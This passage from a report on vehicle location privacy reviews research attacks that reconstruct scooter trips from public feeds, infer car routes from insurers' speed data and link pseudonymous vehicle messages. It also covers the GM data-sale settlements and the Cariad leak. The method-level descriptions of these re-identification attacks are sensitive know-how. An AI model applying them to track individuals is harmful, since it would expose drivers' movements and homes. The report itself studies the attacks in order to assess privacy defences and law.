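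Das and Nicklas (2026), in *Precision Leads Recalling You! Improved Location Privacy for Shared Mobility Services*, tried to work out where each trip began and ended from these feeds alone. They downloaded vehicle positions in Brussels every six minutes for a month, and in the German town of Bamberg every ten minutes for a week. When a scooter disappears from the feed, someone has probably rented it, and it will reappear somewhere else under a new identifier. The feed also gives each vehicle's remaining battery range in metres. The attacker looks for a vehicle that reappears with less range, at a distance that fits both the drop in range and the elapsed time.

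In one example from Brussels, 14 vehicles had a remaining range of exactly 10,219 m at 10 a.m. Twenty minutes later, two of them had gone. The attack found two possible destinations for one of these vehicles, 1.7 km and 5.8 km away. Its range had dropped too little for a 5.8 km trip, which ruled out the farther destination.

Das and Nicklas checked the results using a failure in the privacy protection. About 12% of the Brussels entries kept the same identifier for up to an hour and a half, even after a trip had ended, which showed where those vehicles had gone. The attack did not use the identifiers. According to the published figure, it found a single matching destination for 82.91% of the trips.

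The published 82.91% doesn't fit the published counts. The attack matched 85,575 of the 135,697 trips used for checking, or 63%. The same total does produce the published 9.1% for trips with several possible destinations, so the error is probably in either the 82.91% or the count of matched trips. Das and Nicklas report 80% for Bamberg, but that is the share of trips for which the attack produced a single answer, right or wrong. Nobody could check those matches because the identifiers in Bamberg changed as they should.

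Even at 63%, this is a serious leak from a live public feed, but the task is very different from removing noise. The attacker starts with exact positions and has to work out which ones belong to the same vehicle. The method uses hand-written rules, with no training. It recovers the two ends of a trip and fills in the route between them with the shortest path on a map. A scooter has a different rider on each trip, so linking its trips doesn't reveal one person's routine. The risk is higher in places with very few scooters, where the same trip repeated at the same hour may well be by the same person.

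Das and Nicklas also tested less precise data. They cut the coordinates to three decimal places, replaced each exact time with one of four parts of the day and rounded down the battery range. The share of vehicles with a unique combination of these values fell from 99.98% to 8.5%, and the attack's success rate fell from about 83% to 3%.

The 3% comes from the original attack, which the researchers acknowledge they hadn't adapted to the coarser data. An adapted attack would probably do better. An attacker who downloads the feed every six minutes knows roughly when each vehicle appeared, even if the feed gives only "morning". Limiting downloads to one every half hour would hide more of the timing, and in their test it left 24% of trips open to the attack. However, someone with several accounts could get around the limit.

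The coarser coordinates also do little to hide where a scooter is parked. In Brussels, three decimal places define a cell of about 111 m by 70 m, so someone who always guesses the centre will be wrong by about 35 m on average, much less than VehiTrack's 0.2 km. Unlike noise that hides a place, rounding protects privacy by making it harder to tell which vehicle went where.

### Routes inferred from an insurer's speed data

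Some car insurers base their prices on how customers drive. In *Location Privacy in Usage-based Automotive Insurance*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2019) report that many of these insurers' programmes record speed instead of location and advertise this as protecting privacy. They tested whether an attacker could work out a car's route from its starting point and second-by-second speed. An insurer would often know the starting point, because premiums usually depend partly on the customer's home address.

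The attack uses a hidden Markov model whose hidden states are road segments. Starting from the known junction, the attacker uses the recorded speeds to calculate how long the car would have needed to reach the next junction on each road it could have taken. They drop a road if the car would have been speeding for too much of the time, taken the bend too fast, or needed far more or less time than traffic would explain. For the remaining roads, they compare the recorded speeds with those expected from the speed limit and traffic, and give a route a higher score the more closely they match.

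Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on 120 trips by volunteers in New Jersey, averaging 12 km. The true route was among the ten highest-scoring candidates for nearly 60% of the trips. In nine trips for which they give details, traffic information reduced the total number of candidate routes from 383 to 255. Google Maps doesn't provide past traffic, so they used traffic from the same time of day on a later date. An attacker who collected it during the trip might do better.

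Their highest-scoring route ended within 1 km of the true destination in 76% of cases, compared with 33% for an earlier method. These percentages fit a sample of 34, or a multiple of 34, but not all 120 trips, so the destination test seems to have covered only some of them. Zhou and colleagues also appear to have taken the earlier method's figure from its original publication, which may have used different trips.

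The insurer's data contain no positions, so this attack has no noise to remove. It still supports the idea behind the trajectory attacks, that roads limit a car's movements enough for indirect evidence to reveal its route. But an attacker with ten candidate routes, and a 40% chance that none is right, knows much less than one who can place a taxi to within 0.2 km every twenty seconds.

The proposed defence also differs from obfuscation. An insurer that charges for speeding needs only a total, so the car can add random numbers to the individual speeds that cancel out in the sum. The insurer gets the exact total but can't read any single speed. The attack found no routes when every speed was masked, but when half were masked, the true route was among its top ten candidates for 12.8% of trips. The scheme relies on the device in the car following the protocol, and the insurer usually supplies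 that device.

### Messages between vehicles

Cars with short-range radio can broadcast their position, speed and direction to warn others nearby. To make tracking harder, the European (ETSI) and American (SAE) standards have each car change its pseudonym, a temporary identifier, during a journey. In the doctoral thesis *Privacy Leakage Quantification in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, Daramas (2026) tested how well this works under both standards. Depending on the standard and the method, an attacker could fully reconstruct between 65% and 98% of trajectories.

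The messages came from a simulation on a road network modelled on Cologne. Daramas examined two collections of real messages, from Wyoming and Tampa, but found them unsuitable for measuring privacy. The simulated cars followed the standards, and the simulation provided the correct answers for checking the attack, but this tested a standard rather than real traffic. An attacker would also need receivers close enough to pick up the messages, and few cars send them yet.

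One method uses the list of recent positions that a message can include. If a car changes its pseudonym but its next message still includes this list, the attacker can match it to the positions sent under the old pseudonym. Almost every link found this way was correct, and the method found about 93% of all links. The other methods predict where a car should be next, using either separate probabilities for its position, speed and direction or a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of a vehicle's movement with each new message. Adding speed and direction to the position made little difference.

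A single missing link breaks a trajectory, so if misses were independent, an attacker who found 93% of links would complete only about 65% of the trips in which a car changed its pseudonym six times.

An attacker's confidence can also be misleading, as one version of the probability method shows. On messages that followed the American standard, about 30% of its links were wrong, yet its average uncertainty was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding speed and direction reduced that uncertainty to below 0.01 but made the links almost no more accurate. Shokri and colleagues had already distinguished certainty from correctness in the same way.

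As with the scooters, the positions contain no deliberate noise, and the attacker only has to decide which of them belong together. In the taxi experiments, the reports were already in order under one identifier. An attacker facing a service that combined changing pseudonyms with noise would have to link the reports and correct for the noise at the same time, and 0.4 km of noise would make two cars on the same street very hard to tell apart. None of these three studies tested that combination.

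### Carmakers hold the exact positions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar collected precise locations and driving behaviour directly from millions of vehicles, without needing to infer where customers had been, and sold the data without drivers' consent. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates the FTC's final order to 14 January 2026. The order bans GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and let them switch off precise location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

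State cases followed. In May, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million over the sale of data about hundreds of thousands of residents (Bloomberg Law, *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe*, 2026). On 29 October, it settled with a coalition of 36 attorneys general for $220 million (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, 2026). A lawsuit by Texas was still open at that point (Smalley, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, 2026).

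GM earned about $20 million nationwide from selling the data, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, and Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. If both figures cover the same sales, GM earned about $2 per driver. That was a bulk price for a mix of location and behaviour data, so it doesn't show what a stranger would pay to find one particular car.

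Smalley reports that insurers received the number of drives, their start and end times, and counts of hard braking and speeding. These summaries would not be enough for the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which needs a speed for every second. But the brokers also bought location data, so anyone with access to it did not need to infer a route.

Exact positions have also leaked by accident. In December 2024, the German magazine Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data on 800,000 electric cars and their owners' contact details exposed for months. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) puts the number of cars with precise locations at 460,000. The locations were accurate to 10 cm, and reporters used them to follow more than 30 Hamburg police cars and find two politicians' cars, according to Techzine. The Chaos Computer Club,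 a German hackers' association, had found the keys to the cloud storage in a copy of an application's memory.

Volkswagen says it has fixed the fault. In a statement quoted by Evertiq, the company argued that the club had needed a high level of expertise, a lot of time and a combination of several datasets to learn anything about individual customers. That may be true, but the hackers only had to do it once to reach hundreds of thousands of cars. They also got names with the positions, and none of the trajectory attacks recovers names.

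The leak may include a rare example of a carmaker reducing the precision of location data. *Volkswagen Data Breach Exposes Location Data of 800,000 EV Owners*, an article on a little-known website, reports that the precise positions belonged to Volkswagen and Seat cars, while those of Audi and Škoda cars were accurate only to 10 km. But CarSifu's report, from the news agency DPA, lists all four brands among the cars with precise locations. If the first account is right, the company gave Audi and Škoda drivers far more protection than the noise in the taxi experiments would have, but gave Volkswagen and Seat drivers hardly any.

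Besides the Cariad case, Daramas describes a badly configured cloud service at Toyota that exposed the locations of about 2.15 million users in Japan over a decade, and a flaw at Subaru that a hacker could use to look up where cars had been.

Kurz (2026) writes in *Die Auto-Branche als verlängerter Arm der Geheimdienste* that German carmakers must now secretly hand over data about a car, its driver and its passengers when an intelligence service requests it. Industry associations want more clarity about how much data carmakers have to provide. Noise added inside the car would limit what a carmaker could hand over, but noise added later would not if the company also keeps the exact data.

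### When is a location "precise" in law?

Several US states give extra protection to precise geolocation, which they define by a radius. California's definition, which voters approved in 2020, covers data used or intended to be used to locate a person within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 m). Virginia's 2021 law uses 1,750 feet (533 m).

Sequence attacks on the taxi data had average errors of about 0.2 km, and up to 0.4 km when the taxis used TransProtect. These averages are within both limits, but individual estimates can still fall outside them. At most 39% of estimates can be more than 564 m off if the average error is 0.22 km, and at most 71% if it is 0.4 km.

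In Rome, the single-report attack missed the taxis by 0.65 km on average, which is outside California's radius for precise location, while VehiTrack missed them by 0.22 km, which is well inside it. In San Francisco, the single-report attack's error of 0.51 km was already inside the radius. A company that assessed its data one report at a time could therefore conclude that the Rome data were not precise, even though a buyer could make them precise again with an attack like VehiTrack.

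California's wording might still cover such data, since it depends partly on what someone uses the data for. A buyer who runs an attack to find a car is using the reports to locate a person. The seller may know nothing about the attack, so it is less clear whether the seller is selling precise geolocation.

Moderate noise wouldn't raise this problem, because the data would already be precise. Planar Laplace noise at ε = 5 per km leaves 77% of reports within 564 m of the true position. A service would have to move reports by about 0.67 km on average to put half of them more than 564 m away.

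Rounding also has to be coarse to take coordinates outside California's definition. The circle in that definition has an area of 1.00 km². In San Francisco, coordinates with two decimal places define a cell of 0.98 km², which is just small enough to be covered. A service that dropped digits to avoid the definition would have to keep only one decimal place, and the resulting cell of about 98 km² is too large to be much use for finding a taxi.

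### Who could run an attack, and what else could they do?

Getting the target's reports is much harder than processing them. A trained network can process a trip in a fraction of a second, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

| Source of a car's location | Precision | What someone needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's server | As fine as 10 cm in the Cariad leak | A legal power, a job with access, or a security flaw |
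| Data broker | Depends on what the carmaker sold | Money, and a broker willing to sell |
| Number-plate camera | The exact place, but only where there is a camera | Access to the cameras or their records |
| Noisy reports and a sequence attack | About 0.2 to 0.4 km in the taxi tests | The reports, knowledge of the noise, and local trips for training |

Most of these people would have easier ways to locate a car. An employee or hacker who can reach a carmaker's server will usually find exact positions there. A police force with cameras can read a number plate, which also identifies the car. Noisy reports become worth attacking when the exact positions never leave the vehicle, or when a company keeps them to itself and shares only a noisy copy.

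In the first case, the attacker might be the service itself or someone who breaks into it. The service has every report in order, usually under a customer's name, and it computed the matrix. In the second case, the attacker might be anyone who buys the noisy copy. An intelligence service has easier ways to get the data, but a buyer may have no other way, so the attack may still put the people in that dataset at risk.

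### Two views of the risk

On one view, these attacks turn data that companies regard as safe into tracking data, at low cost and for many people at once. Studies of real services partly support this. Scooter companies, insurers and vehicle standards bodies each chose a protection that seemed reasonable, and researchers got around much of each one with a map and some simple assumptions about movement. The attacks also put more people at risk than physical surveillance does, because following a car in person takes a team for each target, while a trained network can process a whole city's trips overnight.

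The low cost applies only once someone has the location data and a neural network suited to it. RAoPT did much worse when its training data didn't match the target data, and nobody testing it had to get location reports from a company unwilling to share them.

The other view is that the attacks matter mainly to people who design protections, because exact positions and number-plate cameras are much easier to use. All the known harm to drivers fits this view. The cases against GM concerned data that the company sold, and the Cariad and Toyota leaks exposed positions that needed no reconstruction. Better noise in a navigation app will do little to protect a carmaker's customers if the carmaker stores their exact positions for years.

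The second view describes the present better, but it depends on exact positions staying easy to get, which the orders against GM are meant to change. If regulators make exact data expensive or risky to sell, companies will have reason to sell noisy data instead, with the legal radius as their target. The attacks would then matter to far more people than they do now. Given the taxi experiments, a regulator would be wrong to accept noisy trajectories as anonymous just because each report is vague.

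The most useful evidence would be an inventory of which vehicle services add noise to trajectories, whether they add it in the car, how much they add, and who receives the result. If almost none share noisy trajectories, the first view describes a future risk. Regulators could collect this information more easily than researchers, because the orders against GM already require reviews of its privacy practices.

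A field test would show how well the attacks work outside taxi data. Volunteers could drive their own cars for a few months, with a realistic amount of noise added to their location reports, while a separate team tried to find their homes and other regular stops. The team should train only on other drivers' data, and the study should compare its results with those of an attacker who has the same maps and traffic data but no reports. If the team placed most of the homes to within 100 m, it would be hard to argue that the attacks concern only designers. If it did little better than the attacker without reports, the second view would be much stronger.

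To tell which method is cheapest, we would need to know what a broker charges for one person's exact movements, what access to camera records costs, and how much skilled work it takes to attack a service's noisy data. Court files and breach investigations could show which method people choose. A single well-documented case in which someone bought or stole noisy trajectories and used them to find a driver would be better evidence for the first view than another experiment on the Rome taxis.
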